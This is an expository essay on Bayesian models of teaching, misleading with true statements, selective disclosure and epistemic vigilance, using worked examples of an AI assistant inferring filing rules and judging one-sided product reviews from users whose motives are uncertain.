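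We can see why the false statement might be useful by imagining a teacher who has to say the same thing whichever geometry is true. A learner who takes statements literally and starts out thinking the three geometries are equally likely would be 3/4 sure that space is flat after hearing "180 degrees". Averaged over the three possible truths, the loss from this learner's mistakes is 0.58 after "180 degrees", 0.98 after "more than 180", and 1.33 after "less than 180". So if the learner can absorb only one message, "180 degrees" does the least harm.

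In Ham and colleagues' simulations, a teacher with a small λ uses "180 degrees" for all three geometries. As λ grows, the teacher returns to true statements. This result requires two changes to the usual model: some mistakes must be penalized less than others, and the teacher must have no fixed quota for how often to use each statement. The researchers chose the penalties themselves and haven't yet tested the model on people.

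If the model is right, an assistant should not assume that a hint is true just because the user means to help. Suppose the assistant thinks the user's rule is equally likely to be "all meals" or "all meals except those with clients". If it expects a user with the second rule in mind to say "all meals" 30% of the time, then hearing "all meals" still leaves a 23% chance that there is an exception. That chance is high enough for the assistant to notice if the user has put earlier client meals in a different category. It may also justify asking the user, especially since users may simplify a rule that the assistant could easily have handled in full.

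### How could an assistant tell these cases apart?

The best-tested sign is whether the user could have given a complete hint. Children explored more when the teacher stopped partway through or seemed not to know the toy, and adults excused teachers for omitting things the teachers didn't know. An assistant could look for similar signs, such as whether the user has opened the sheet that contains the duplicates. It could also check whether the user wrote the hint for someone else, although the evidence for this is a single experiment with children.

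The user may also not be thinking about the learner at all, and repetition can be a sign of this. *Teaching Without Thinking* (Bass, Espinoza et al., 2024) found that adults in the United States treat repetitiveness as a cue that a teacher is working by rote. If a company gives all its assistants the same instructions, an assistant might do well to read less into what those instructions leave out, though this extrapolates from how people judge human teachers.

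A user's record on questions the assistant can check is good evidence of knowledge, and even four-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate. It is much weaker evidence of intent. In the simplified model with four possible answers, each wrong answer is only 4/3 times as likely from someone who knows the truth and wants to mislead as from someone who is guessing. If guessers outnumber these misleaders by a hundred to one, it takes sixteen wrong answers in a row to make the two explanations about equally likely. Even this calculation may lead the assistant to suspect the user too soon, because one false belief can produce many wrong answers. The model also doesn't allow for misleaders who sometimes tell the truth.

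Follow-up questions might distinguish these cases more quickly. A user who forgot the duplicates may remember them if the assistant asks whether there is anything else to fix. A user who simplified the rule can give the full version if asked about exceptions. A mistaken user may change their mind when the assistant shows them the result of its check. None of these studies tested whether such answers reliably distinguish honest failures from one another or from bad intent, and a user who left out the duplicates on purpose could reply that there was nothing else to fix.

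## What if the user picks true hints in order to mislead?

A person can mislead an assistant without lying to it. Suppose a colleague dislikes the office's new assistant and wants it to make a mess of the archive, so that everyone goes back to filing by hand. The colleague knows which rule is right and won't say anything false, because someone might check, but they can still choose which true example to give.

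The teaching model can describe this person if its helpfulness parameter, α, is negative. This parameter is the power to which the teacher raises the learner's belief in the right rule. Alister and colleagues explain that when it is negative, the giver prefers hints that lower the learner's chance of reaching the right answer. A hint that doesn't fit the rule still has a probability of zero, so the giver can't lie. This person wants the assistant to be wrong whichever rule is right. Someone who wanted the reports left out regardless of the rule would need a different model, which the next section covers.

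### The archive with a misleading user

Suppose the right rule is "all PDFs", α is −1, and the colleague expects a literal assistant. Such an assistant would give the right rule a probability of 1/3 after seeing an invoice and 1 after seeing a report. Raising these to the power −1 gives weights of 3 and 1, so the colleague points to an invoice with probability 3/4. If the right rule is "invoices only", the colleague cannot mislead, because every true example is an invoice. An assistant that knows how the colleague chooses would therefore give "invoices only" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 3/4), or 4/7, after seeing an invoice.

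As a user becomes more determined to mislead, α becomes more negative, and in the limit the user always points to an invoice. Pointing to an invoice is then equally likely under either rule, so the correct belief returns to 1/2.

| How the user chooses | Chance that a user who knows "all PDFs" is right shows an invoice | Correct belief in "invoices only" after an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Helps (α = 1) | 1/4 | 4/5 |
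| Picks at random (α = 0) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Misleads (α = −1) | 3/4 | 4/7 |
| Always gives the most misleading hint | 1 | 1/2 |

An assistant that assumes one round of teaching gives a probability of 4/5 to the rule the hint suggests, whether the person choosing the hint is helpful or misleading. If the right rule is "all PDFs" and the colleague always shows an invoice, this assistant lowers the probability of the right rule from 1/2 to 1/5. That drop is what the colleague gains from the assistant's misplaced trust. An assistant that knew what the colleague was doing would learn nothing from the invoice and stay at 1/2.

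### What does the misleader expect the assistant to think?

A misleader's choice of hint depends on how they expect the assistant to interpret each one. If the colleague thinks the assistant expects one round of teaching, they expect an invoice to leave the right rule with a probability of only 1/5, so with α at −1 they show an invoice 5/6 of the time. If the colleague thinks the assistant already suspects them and will believe "invoices only" with a probability of just 4/7, an invoice does less damage, and they show one 7/10 of the time.

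Each round of this reasoning strengthens the code shared by the user and the assistant if the user is helpful, but partly undoes the previous round if the user is trying to mislead. In the misleading case, the assistant's belief in "invoices only" goes from 4/7 to 10/17 to 24/41 and settles at about 0.586.

In the archive, an invoice is always the more misleading choice, because a report reveals everything. But in the rectangle game, where a learner guesses a hidden rectangle from points labelled as inside or outside it, the most misleading hint can depend on how the misleader expects the learner to respond. Alister and colleagues explain that a trusting learner will draw a tight rectangle around the inside points. A misleader who expects this can make a tight rectangle wrong, for instance by choosing points close together in the middle. A learner who realises this should draw a larger rectangle.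 But a misleader who expects a suspicious learner may choose points nearer the true edges, since the learner won't draw tightly, and a learner who realises that should draw tightly after all.

This regress can go on forever. Suppose the colleague can point only to a plain invoice or to an invoice with a report attached, and both files fit both rules. The assistant expects a helpful user to pick the plain invoice for "invoices only" and the one with the report for "all PDFs". A misleader who feels trusted swaps them. An assistant that expects the swap infers the opposite rule from each file, and a misleader who expects that goes back to the helpful choice. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini) studies games in which players can tell the truth in order to deceive, as this misleader does. The only stable outcome in the example is for the misleader to pick a file at random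 and for the assistant to ignore which one it was.

People seem to take the other person's trust into account when they mislead. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) first asked 96 students what they would say in situations where they had a reason to hide something. In one, a man has won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost more than that at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. He could mislead her by mentioning only the poker winnings, or be uninformative by remarking that a lot of people were gambling. Across all the situations, the students told the truth 37% of the time, misled 37% of the time, were uninformative 15% of the time and lied 10% of the time.

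Ransom and colleagues think people avoid uninformative answers partly because such answers arouse suspicion. A misleading answer sounds cooperative, but it contains some truth that a suspicious listener can use. To test this trade-off, they had participants play a game as a pirate who knows which of four treasure maps is genuine and has to give an explorer a hint by marking places where there really is treasure. Participants chose between a helpful hint, an uninformative one that fitted all four maps equally well, and a misleading one that resembled a false map.

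Participants chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more of the false maps. In the first experiment, 120 students had to infer how suspicious the explorer had reason to be from the number of deceivers in the pirate's crew. Their choices didn't respond to this level of suspicion. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the explorer expected a hint from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people in the analysis misled far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. Users may therefore be more likely to mislead an assistant known for trusting them, and may give vague hints instead to one known to be suspicious.

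### Can people learn from someone who is misleading them?

Alister and colleagues studied the learner's side of the problem. They recruited 798 people online to play eight rounds of the rectangle game, with four clues per round. The clues came from one of four kinds of provider. One was helpful, and another picked points at random. The other two wanted the learner to guess wrong but could not lie. The "misleading" provider believed that the learner trusted them, and the "uninformative" provider knew that the learner did not.

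About half the participants read a cover story about the provider, a student called Ellie. In the unhelpful versions, Ellie would earn more the further participants' guesses were from the true rectangle. The other participants had only the clues. In two of the eight rounds, everyone saw equivalent clues, so any difference between the groups' guesses had to come from what they assumed about the provider. In the other six, each group saw the kind of clues its provider would choose.

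In every group, people generalised as if the provider was helping. Those with a helpful provider drew slightly tighter rectangles, but the difference was much smaller than the model predicts. Most people who had read about a misleading Ellie had understood the story, as 83% of them correctly identified her as unhelpful at the end. The pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at people who had identified their provider correctly.

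In the second experiment, the researchers showed 804 new participants the true rectangle after every other round. People with a helpful provider now drew tighter rectangles, and everyone else drew wider ones. But participants treated misleading and uninformative clues much like random ones, with estimated values of α close to zero. Under the model, a learner facing a misleading provider should favour the largest rectangles that fit the clues, but most people still avoided these. Many wrote that they didn't know how to interpret the clues and had just guessed.

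The experiments also tested whether people could tell what kind of provider they had. The table shows the percentage who identified their provider correctly at the end.

| Experiment | Helpful provider | Random provider | Misleading provider | Uninformative provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with story | 82% | 64% | 83% | 89% |
| First, without story | 46% | 30% | 5% | 47% |
| Second, with story | 94% | 51% | 81% | 82% |
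| Second, without story | 76% | 30% | 3% | 47% |

Participants chose from four answers, and the researchers accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative" for both unhelpful providers. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time for these two. Accuracy for the uninformative provider was 47%, no better than chance. For the misleading provider it was only 5% and 3%, so nearly everyone took the clues to be helpful or random, probably because a hint designed to fool a trusting learner has to look helpful. People who had no story did not recognize the misleading provider even after seeing the true rectangle four times.

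In *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2024) report that people still struggled to learn the misleading strategies after practising deception themselves. Alister and colleagues had suggested that such practice might help by making it easier to consider what an unhelpful provider intends. It may not have helped because there are many ways to mislead someone about a rectangle, so remembering your own way doesn't tell you which one the provider is using.

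*When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), the journal version of this research, includes a third experiment. When the clues were random, people had trouble giving up the assumption that the provider was helping, and having been providers themselves seems to have made this worse. The paper concludes that people have a "helpful bias", meaning that in this task they assumed the provider meant to help unless they got explicit feedback, and even then adjusted less than they should have under the Bayesian model. It also says that people usually recognised unhelpful providers. In the 2023 experiments, that was true of people who had read the cover story, but not of those who had to judge from misleading clues alone.

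The size of the bias is uncertain. The model gave every rectangle the same starting probability. If people expected small or medium rectangles, they would have avoided large ones whatever they thought of the provider. Alister and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably exaggerated the differences they predicted between the groups. They also note that in other settings people sometimes start out expecting unhelpful evidence, so the bias may not apply everywhere.

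### An easier game and a harder test

People did adjust to misleaders in a simpler game. In *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011) had pairs of students play with a row of three squares that hid a boat one, two or three squares long. One student saw the boat and chose which two squares to reveal, and the other bet on whether the remaining square contained boat or water. There were only six possible combinations of boat length and position, and each pair played 48 rounds. The researchers modelled helpers with an α of 1 and misleaders with an α of −1.

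Suppose the left and middle squares show boat and the right square is hidden. The boat could be two or three squares long. A helper with the three-square boat would have revealed both ends, which shows its full length, and helpers did this 98% of the time. Misleaders hid one end 99% of the time. Learners who knew their partner's motive used this difference as the model predicts, and were more inclined to bet on boat when the partner was a misleader.

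These figures also show that a learner gains little from understanding a misleader. If informants otherwise chose evenly between the squares, a learner with a helper should be about 97% sure that the hidden square is water, while a learner with a misleader should be only about 60% sure that it is boat. On average, learners assigned a probability of 0.87 to the correct answer with helpers and 0.51 with misleaders, which is about chance.

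In a second experiment, Warner and colleagues did not tell learners what their partner wanted. Learners rated their partners from −10 (extremely deceptive) to 10 (extremely helpful), giving helpers an average of 3.94 and misleaders −2.47. This is much better than the 3% and 5% in the rectangle game, perhaps because there were fewer possibilities and more rounds. But they excluded 15 of the 46 pairs for apparently misunderstanding the instructions, so the remaining learners may have been unusually good at the game.

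An obvious defence is to check what the other person says. In *To catch a liar*, Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011) let learners do this in a version of the rectangle game where informants could lie. Learners had five turns per rectangle and could use each one to ask for a hint or test a point themselves. They knew their informant might be deceptive. Deceptive informants lied in 41% of their hints and often gave true but unhelpful ones, such as a point far outside the rectangle. Learners checked 29% of hints from deceptive informants and 28% from helpful ones, and more than a third never checked any.

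Learners still rated deceptive informants lower, at an average of 9.48 compared with 16.64 for helpful ones, where 11 was neutral. Ratings were higher when more of an informant's hints had passed a check, and lower when more had failed. Checking hints works against someone who lies, but someone who misleads with only true hints will pass every check and may gain trust each time. An assistant that checks whether the invoice belongs in the archive will find that it does. Montague and colleagues suggest comparing what a person says with the most helpful thing they could have said. In the archive example, the assistant would ask whether the user could have shown a report, but it can judge this only once it has some other evidence about the right rule.

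### What an assistant can do about it

A computer program can do calculations that people find difficult in the rectangle game. Given that a provider has an α of −1 and expects to be trusted, it can work out how likely each rectangle is and favour the large ones. So the human results don't show that an assistant would fail to adjust. But the program must be given the sign of α, or enough evidence to infer it, as well as what the provider expects of it. If it wrongly assumes the provider is helping, it will get the wrong answer even if its calculations are accurate.

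The table shows how much this matters, using the logarithmic score from the earlier comparison of literal and pedagogic assistants, averaged over the two equally common rules. The misleaders always show an invoice, and the suspicious assistant treats every invoice as if it came from one of them.

| Assistant | Belief in "invoices only" after an invoice | Score with teaching users | Score with misleading users |
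|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 4/5 | −0.313 | −0.916 |
| Literal | 2/3 | −0.340 | −0.752 |
| Suspicious | 1/2 | −0.433 | −0.693 |

If every user either teaches or misleads in this way, the pedagogic assistant does best when fewer than about one in seven users mislead, and the suspicious assistant does best only when more than about 61% do. Between those figures, the literal assistant does best, even though its model of both kinds of user is wrong. For most assistants, probably far fewer than one in seven of their own users mislead, but an assistant that reads emails from strangers or negotiates with a seller might meet more people who do.

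Too much suspicion has also caused problems for people. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) found that people could tell biased sources from unbiased ones but did not fully correct for the bias. After dealing with biased sources, they also tended to see unbiased sources as biased. They put so much effort into learning about the sources that they did worse at the task.

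Feedback about the right answer can help an assistant identify a misleading user, though it may take a while. Suppose a user points to an invoice, and the assistant later discovers that all PDFs belonged in the archive. This is four times as likely if the user always misleads as if the user teaches with an α of 1. If it happens with three separate folders, it is 64 times as likely, but only eight times as likely as with a literal user, who carelessly picks any file that fits. If literal users are a hundred times as common as misleading ones, this user is still more than twelve times as likely to be literal as misleading. The assistant can stop assuming that this user chooses invoices to teach it something before it determines which explanation is right.

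## What if the user shows only the evidence for one side?

Suppose a user who sells coffee machines wants a shopping assistant to recommend one, and shows it a single glowing but genuine review. Unlike the colleague who wanted the archive to go wrong, this seller doesn't need the assistant to make a mistake. They want the recommendation whether the machine is good or bad, and if it is good, an accurate recommendation gives them what they want. *Selective disclosure* means showing only some of the true evidence you have in order to influence what a listener believes.

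Selected facts can be as persuasive as lies. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, used language models to write articles that were positive or negative about their subject. Some of the articles used only true statements from mainstream news reports, while others exaggerated or made things up. The false articles changed readers' opinions a lot, but no more than the selectively true ones did. Checking each statement for accuracy would have caught the lies but missed the selective use of facts.

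### How a sceptical listener forces disclosure

The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of persuasion in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In the version that later experiments use, a persuader holds N pieces of evidence and can show up to K of them. The persuader can't fake evidence and wants the listener's opinion to be as high as possible, while the listener wants it to be accurate.

If K equals N, the persuader can show everything, and a sceptical listener can make withholding evidence hurt the persuader's case. Suppose that every seller has exactly one review of between one and five stars, that all five ratings are equally common, and that the assistant knows this. If nobody showed a review, the assistant would assume three stars for each machine, so sellers with four or five stars would gain by showing theirs. The remaining sellers would then average two stars, so those with three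 would gain by showing theirs too. That would lower the average among sellers who show nothing to 1.5, so those with two stars would also show theirs. Only the one-star sellers would have nothing to gain, so the assistant could infer their rating from the missing review.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Buyers end up expecting any information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable, as Milgrom puts it in the paper's abstract, and their expectation is correct.

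The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives an example of how much a listener can learn from what a speaker leaves out. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and someone who has seen ten flips reports three heads. Taken at face value, three heads make it 89% likely that the coin favours heads. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%. The reporter's rule can mislead only a listener who is wrong about it.

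Unravelling also requires the listener to know that the persuader had something to show. Suppose half the sellers have no reviews, and their machines would average three stars if anyone reviewed them. Silent sellers' machines would then average about 2.6 stars, so sellers with one or two stars can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who have no reviews.

### One good review, but out of how many?

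When K is smaller than N, even an honest seller has to leave some reviews out. If sellers can show only one review, a seller with ten good reviews omits nine, and so does a seller with one good review and nine bad ones. The assistant therefore can't assume that the omitted reviews are bad. If it knows that sellers show their best reviews, it can conclude only that the omitted ones are no better than the one it sees.

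How much a good review is worth then depends on how many the seller had to choose from. Suppose that a review is good with probability 0.7 if the machine is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and that the two kinds of machine are equally common. The seller can show one review and shows a good one whenever possible. The probability of having at least one good review to show is:

1 − 0.3^N for a good machine

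1 − 0.7^N for a bad machine

With three reviews, these are 0.973 and 0.657. So if the seller shows a good review, the probability that the machine is good is 0.973 ÷ (0.973 + 0.657), or 0.60.

| Reviews the seller holds | Chance that a bad machine has a good review | Probability of "good machine" after a good review | Probability of "good machine" after a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
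| 3 | 66% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.51 | 0.0002 |

With ten reviews, nearly every bad machine has a good one, so the review shown to the assistant is almost no evidence that the machine is good. The correct probability that it is good is 0.51. An assistant that assumed the seller was teaching would instead be practically certain that the machine was good, because a helpful seller who knew it was bad would show a good review only if all ten were good, which would happen about six times in a million.

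The assistant needs to know N, the number of reviews the seller has, but often won't. If it thinks one review and ten are equally likely, then after seeing a good review it should put the probability that the machine is good at 0.57. Assuming the larger number as a precaution can cause a large error. If the assistant assumes the seller had ten reviews to choose from, but the seller had only one, which was bad, and honestly showed it, the assistant will be almost certain that the machine is bad. The correct probability that the machine is good is 0.30.

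The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions as N grows. A good review becomes weaker evidence because more bad machines have one, while a bad review becomes stronger evidence because the seller must have had nothing better. A little selection can therefore help the assistant learn, as measured by the correlation between its belief and the machine's true quality. This correlation is 0.40 when the seller holds one review, 0.44 with two, 0.41 with three and 0.12 with ten.

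### An experiment with urns

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on 414 students in New York. In each round, a sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and then saw N balls drawn from it. Each ball had a letter on it. A was the most common letter in the red urn (45%, against 10% in the yellow urn), and D was the most common in the yellow urn. The sender could show a receiver up to K of these balls, and the receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more the higher the estimate, whatever the urn's colour.

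K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, which made six versions of the game. Each student played 30 rounds of a single version and knew both K and N. The researchers analysed the last 15 rounds.

Senders who could show everything often hid bad evidence, as earlier experiments had also found. They showed 66% of what they could when they had one ball and 63% when they had three. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from showed at least 95% of the number allowed, but they picked their best balls.

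To measure this, Farina and colleagues scored each ball from 4 for an A to 1 for a D and counted a missing ball as a D. Showing balls at random would give an average score of 2.5.

| | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, average grade shown | 2.31 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| K = 1, model's prediction | 2.57 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| K = 3, average grade shown | 2.27 | 3.24 | 3.54 |
| K = 3, model's prediction | 2.52 | 3.52 | 3.98 |

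Senders were selective, but less so than the model predicts. Across the six versions, 24% of senders followed the predicted strategy in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% followed it in at least 12 of them.

Part of the shortfall came from senders whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*. When the urn was red, they showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they passed over the good balls and often showed the worst ones, even though they could have shown an A without lying. With K at 3, they made up 9% of senders when N was 10 and 17% when N was 50. With N at 10, they averaged 32 points per round, compared with 60 for senders who followed the model closely.

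People who refuse to show misleading evidence make evidence more trustworthy for everyone who receives it. If 17% of sellers refuse to show a good review of a bad machine, a good review from a seller with ten reviews raises the probability that the machine is good to 0.55 instead of 0.51, which is still a weak reason to buy it.

### Sceptical, but not sceptical enough

The receivers understood that the evidence was weaker when the sender had more balls to choose from. When the sender showed a single A, the receivers' average estimate of the probability that the urn was red fell from 0.82 when the sender had only that ball to 0.64 when the sender had 50.

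With one ball, 0.82 is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. With 50 balls, a sender with a yellow urn has at least one A more than 99% of the time, so an A from a fully selective sender should leave the receiver at 0.50. The deception-averse senders justify a somewhat higher guess, but the receivers were still too optimistic. Farina and colleagues compared each guess with the best response to what senders actually did, and found that guesses were too high on average in all six versions, by 5 to 12 percentage points. The result for K at 3 and N at 10 was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

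Receivers made errors of similar size whether a sender had hidden evidence or selected it. They did much better with evidence the sender could not select. Senders hid evidence only about a third of the time in the versions where N equalled K, but selection was almost universal in the others, so selection reduced accuracy more overall. When K was 3 and N was 50, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's colour was only 0.15. A receiver who responded perfectly to the same senders would have reached 0.39.

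Farina and colleagues show that a mix of two kinds of receivers could produce this pattern. Some reason correctly about selection, and others take what they see at face value and ignore what is missing. If so, the moderate average comes from combining the two groups and describes neither.

The researchers also told these receivers N and K and gave them feedback after every round, advantages that an assistant usually lacks. An assistant looking at a review has to estimate how many others the seller could have shown, and it may never learn whether the machine was any good.

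### When weak praise backfires

If a persuader shows the best evidence available and it is weak, the listener learns that there was nothing better. Evidence for a claim can then make the listener less confident in it, which psychologists call the *weak evidence effect*. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may be more inclined to acquit than before the witness spoke.

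Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain this with a change to the teaching model. When every available hint is true and equally informative, their persuasive speaker chooses as follows:

P(hint) ∝ P_listener(wanted conclusion | hint)^β

This is the teacher's equation, with the speaker's preferred conclusion in place of the correct one. The exponent β measures how strongly the speaker wants to persuade, and it works like the teacher's α. The listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker, as a learner does to a teacher.

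A game called the Stick Contest was used to test the idea. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is above or below five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each may show the judge one stick, and the judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

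Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant picked at random, the other four sticks should average five inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2. But if the contestant chose the longest stick, the other four lie between one and six inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average of all five is 4. A judge who was sure the contestant had done this would give "longer" a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. The longest stick would have to measure about 7.7 inches for the expected average to reach five.

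The 723 participants first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show. They then acted as judges and saw a contestant's first stick. Some saw the weakest favourable stick, one inch past the midpoint. Among the 485 participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, this stick led to an average rating of 34.7 for the contestant's claim, on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence backfired. Among the 238 who hadn't expected the strongest stick, the average was 50.1, so the same evidence left them where they began.

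The backfire was real but much smaller than it would have been if the judges had been fully sceptical. As in the urn game, people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. A β of 2.26 best fits the judges' answers. At that value, a seller with one good and one bad review would show the good one about 87% of the time, so the judges apparently expected persuaders to be strongly but not perfectly selective.

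An older explanation involves no reasoning about the speaker. People may have a minimum standard for evidence and count anything below it against the claim. That could also make weak evidence backfire, but it doesn't explain why the effect would depend on what a person expects speakers to show. Barnett and colleagues' model fitted the data best when it accounted for these expectations, although its lead over the minimum-standard model was small compared with the margins of error. They also measured people's expectations rather than changing them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

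What an assistant should infer from one-sided evidence depends on the user who shows it. A lukewarm review counts against the machine if a seller picked it from many, but it is mildly favorable, or at worst neutral, if a customer shared it because it happened to be open.

### When strong praise looks suspicious

Overwhelming evidence can cause a different problem by making listeners doubt the person presenting it. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better* (2018), Perfors, Navarro and Shafto asked 571 people to read a short article that quoted two or three interviewees, either scientists on climate change or voters on a local candidate. Readers most often judged the journalist to be biased when the interviewees all agreed, and impartial when one of them dissented.

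Writers may anticipate this. Another 566 people played the journalist and saw 5, 10 or 15 interviews, in which all but one person strongly supported a claim. They could quote up to three people. Most quoted the dissenter, and they did so as often with 15 interviews as with 5.

Including the dissenter distorted the picture. The fifteen interviewees were 87% confident of the claim on average. Three quotations that included the dissenter averaged 63%, while three without the dissenter averaged 93%, much closer to the overall average. The journalists had instructions to report accurately and also wanted readers to trust them. They may have included the dissenter to avoid looking biased, though Perfors and colleagues acknowledge there could be other reasons.

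An assistant therefore can't judge a selection's fairness by checking for something unfavourable. A seller who expects suspicion can add one mildly critical review to two glowing ones. A customer with fifteen reviews, fourteen of them good, may include the bad one in a smaller selection to be fair, and an assistant that treated that selection as typical would underrate the machine.

### What does it cost to be vigilant?

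*Vigilance* means considering a speaker's knowledge, intentions and incentives when deciding how much to believe a statement. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model to compare a vigilant listener with a credulous one. In its example, an investigator paid by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but doesn't mention that most did not.

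The credulous listener assumes that speakers want to inform. It learns quickly from speakers who do, but those with an agenda can easily manipulate it. The vigilant listener allows for possible bias by considering what else the speaker could have said. It takes longer but gets closer to the truth, even when the speaker cares only about persuasion. For example, if an investigator who wants to promote a drug reports that some patients improved, this suggests that most didn't, because the investigator would have said "most" if that were true.

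The coffee machine example shows how much longer this can take. Suppose several sellers offer the same machine, and each shows the assistant one good review from its own set. If every seller had only one review, the assistant would need good reviews from four sellers to become 95% sure that the machine was good. It would need eight if each seller had picked the best of three reviews, and 103 if each had picked the best of ten.

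A credulous assistant would stop after four sellers in every case. If the machine is bad and each seller picks the best of ten reviews, there is an 89% chance that the first four sellers will all have a good review to show. The credulous assistant would then be 97% sure that the bad machine was good.

Waiting for 103 sellers is impractical, so a vigilant assistant will often have to say that it can't tell. This is the right response to the evidence, but it frustrates an honest seller with a good machine, because showing one more good review does little to set that seller apart.

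### Asking for better evidence

The assistant can avoid some of this by changing what the seller can choose. Farina and colleagues consider several rules that a regulator could impose, and an assistant could turn most of them into requests.

Requiring people to use all the space they have would do little to stop them from hiding evidence, because senders with plenty to choose from already filled nearly all of their space. It would also prevent senders who dislike deceiving others from communicating by leaving out a misleadingly good ball.

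Asking for a particular piece of evidence works better because the user no longer chooses what to show. If the assistant asks for the most recent review and it is good, the probability of a good machine is 0.70 however many reviews the seller holds, provided the assistant can check the dates. If the seller has ten reviews, asking this way raises the correlation between the assistant's belief and the truth from 0.12 to 0.40. But removing choice can discard information. When K is 3, the model predicts a correlation of 0.84 if senders choose from ten balls and 0.69 if they have only three, because the best three of ten also give information about the other seven.

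The assistant could also ask for more reviews. Seeing three good reviews out of ten would raise the probability that the machine is good to 0.62, compared with 0.51 for one. In theory, a larger K never hurts a listener who reasons correctly. Real receivers benefited from it when N was 10, where the correlation between their guesses and the truth rose from 0.26 to 0.62. When N was 50, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, which was not a statistically significant change but shows no sign of a benefit. Receivers were apparently impressed by three As and found it hard to remember that a sender with 50 balls could nearly always find that many.

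A summary of all the evidence, like a nutrition label or a bond rating, is more useful than a few more examples. If the assistant learns that seven of the ten reviews are good, it can be 97% sure that the machine is good, and the seller has no reviews left to pick from. But the assistant must be able to verify the summary. A seller who wouldn't dare to forge a review might still round six good ones up to seven, or leave out the reviews from before the last repair.

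## How should an assistant weigh a hint when the motive is uncertain?

An assistant seldom knows for certain whether a user is teaching, pointing to whatever is handy or trying to mislead it. But it can treat the motive as another unknown to infer along with the rule.

### Inferring the rule and the motive together

Suppose 70% of the archive assistant's users teach with an α of 1, 20% are literal users, and 10% mislead by always showing an invoice. The assistant knows these shares but can't tell which kind of user it has. The two rules are equally likely for every kind of user.

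If only invoices belong in the archive, all three kinds of user show an invoice. If all PDFs belong, a teaching user shows one a quarter of the time, a literal user half the time and a misleading user every time. Averaged over the three kinds, the probability of an invoice in that case is:

0.7 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.375

After seeing an invoice, the assistant should therefore give "invoices only" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.375), or 0.73. If it assumed that everyone was teaching, it would give 0.80. The table shows how the probability divides among the six combinations of user and rule.

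| Kind of user | Before the hint | After an invoice, "invoices only" is right | After an invoice, "all PDFs" is right | After an invoice, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 70% | 50.9% | 12.7% | 63.6% |
| Literal | 20% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 21.8% |
| Misleading | 10% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| All users | 100% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 100% |

The chance that the user is misleading rises only from 10% to 14.5%, because teaching and literal users often show invoices too. If the assistant learns that all PDFs belonged in the archive, that chance rises to 27%. If it learns that only invoices belonged, the chance falls back to 10%, since any user would have shown an invoice.

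With this mix of users, allowing for several motives improves the assistant's answers only slightly. On the logarithmic score from the earlier comparisons, an assistant that allows for them averages −0.403, a literal assistant −0.409 and a pedagogic one −0.413. The literal assistant achieves almost half of the improvement over the pedagogic one while ignoring the other motives. The best-scoring assistant also knew the exact share of users with each motive, which a real assistant would have to estimate. In the tile game, mixing teaching and literal behaviour in the model did not fix the problems with Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot, partly because the best mixture varied so much between people.

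### What would reveal the motive?

Suppose the same person asks for help with several folders, and the assistant finds out afterwards which rule was right. If the user showed an invoice for the first folder and all PDFs belonged there, the chance that the user is misleading is 27%. A second folder like this raises it to 52%, and a third to 74%. If the assistant never finds out which rule was right, seeing invoices for three folders raises the chance only to 28%, about the same as after one folder when it does find out.

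In this model, misleaders never show a report, so a single report would prove that the user isn't one. A shrewder misleader might show a report for a folder they didn't care about to win the assistant's trust.

The assistant can also look for claims it can check. An invoice is a true example under either rule, so it can't reveal whether the user is trying to mislead. But if the user then says that no reports belong in the archive, the assistant may later find that a manager filed reports there last year. This still wouldn't prove bad intent, because the user might be sincerely mistaken.

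The most useful evidence is often available before the person gives any hint. For example, a shopping assistant may know that a seller earns a commission, and it can take this into account from the start.

### Weighing what the speaker stands to gain

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe how a listener could do this. Their speaker cares about a combination of two rewards:

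combined reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

λ is the *benevolence weight*, which runs from 0 for someone who cares only about themselves to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. A speaker with a low λ, like the seller of coffee machines, is indifferent to the listener rather than hostile.

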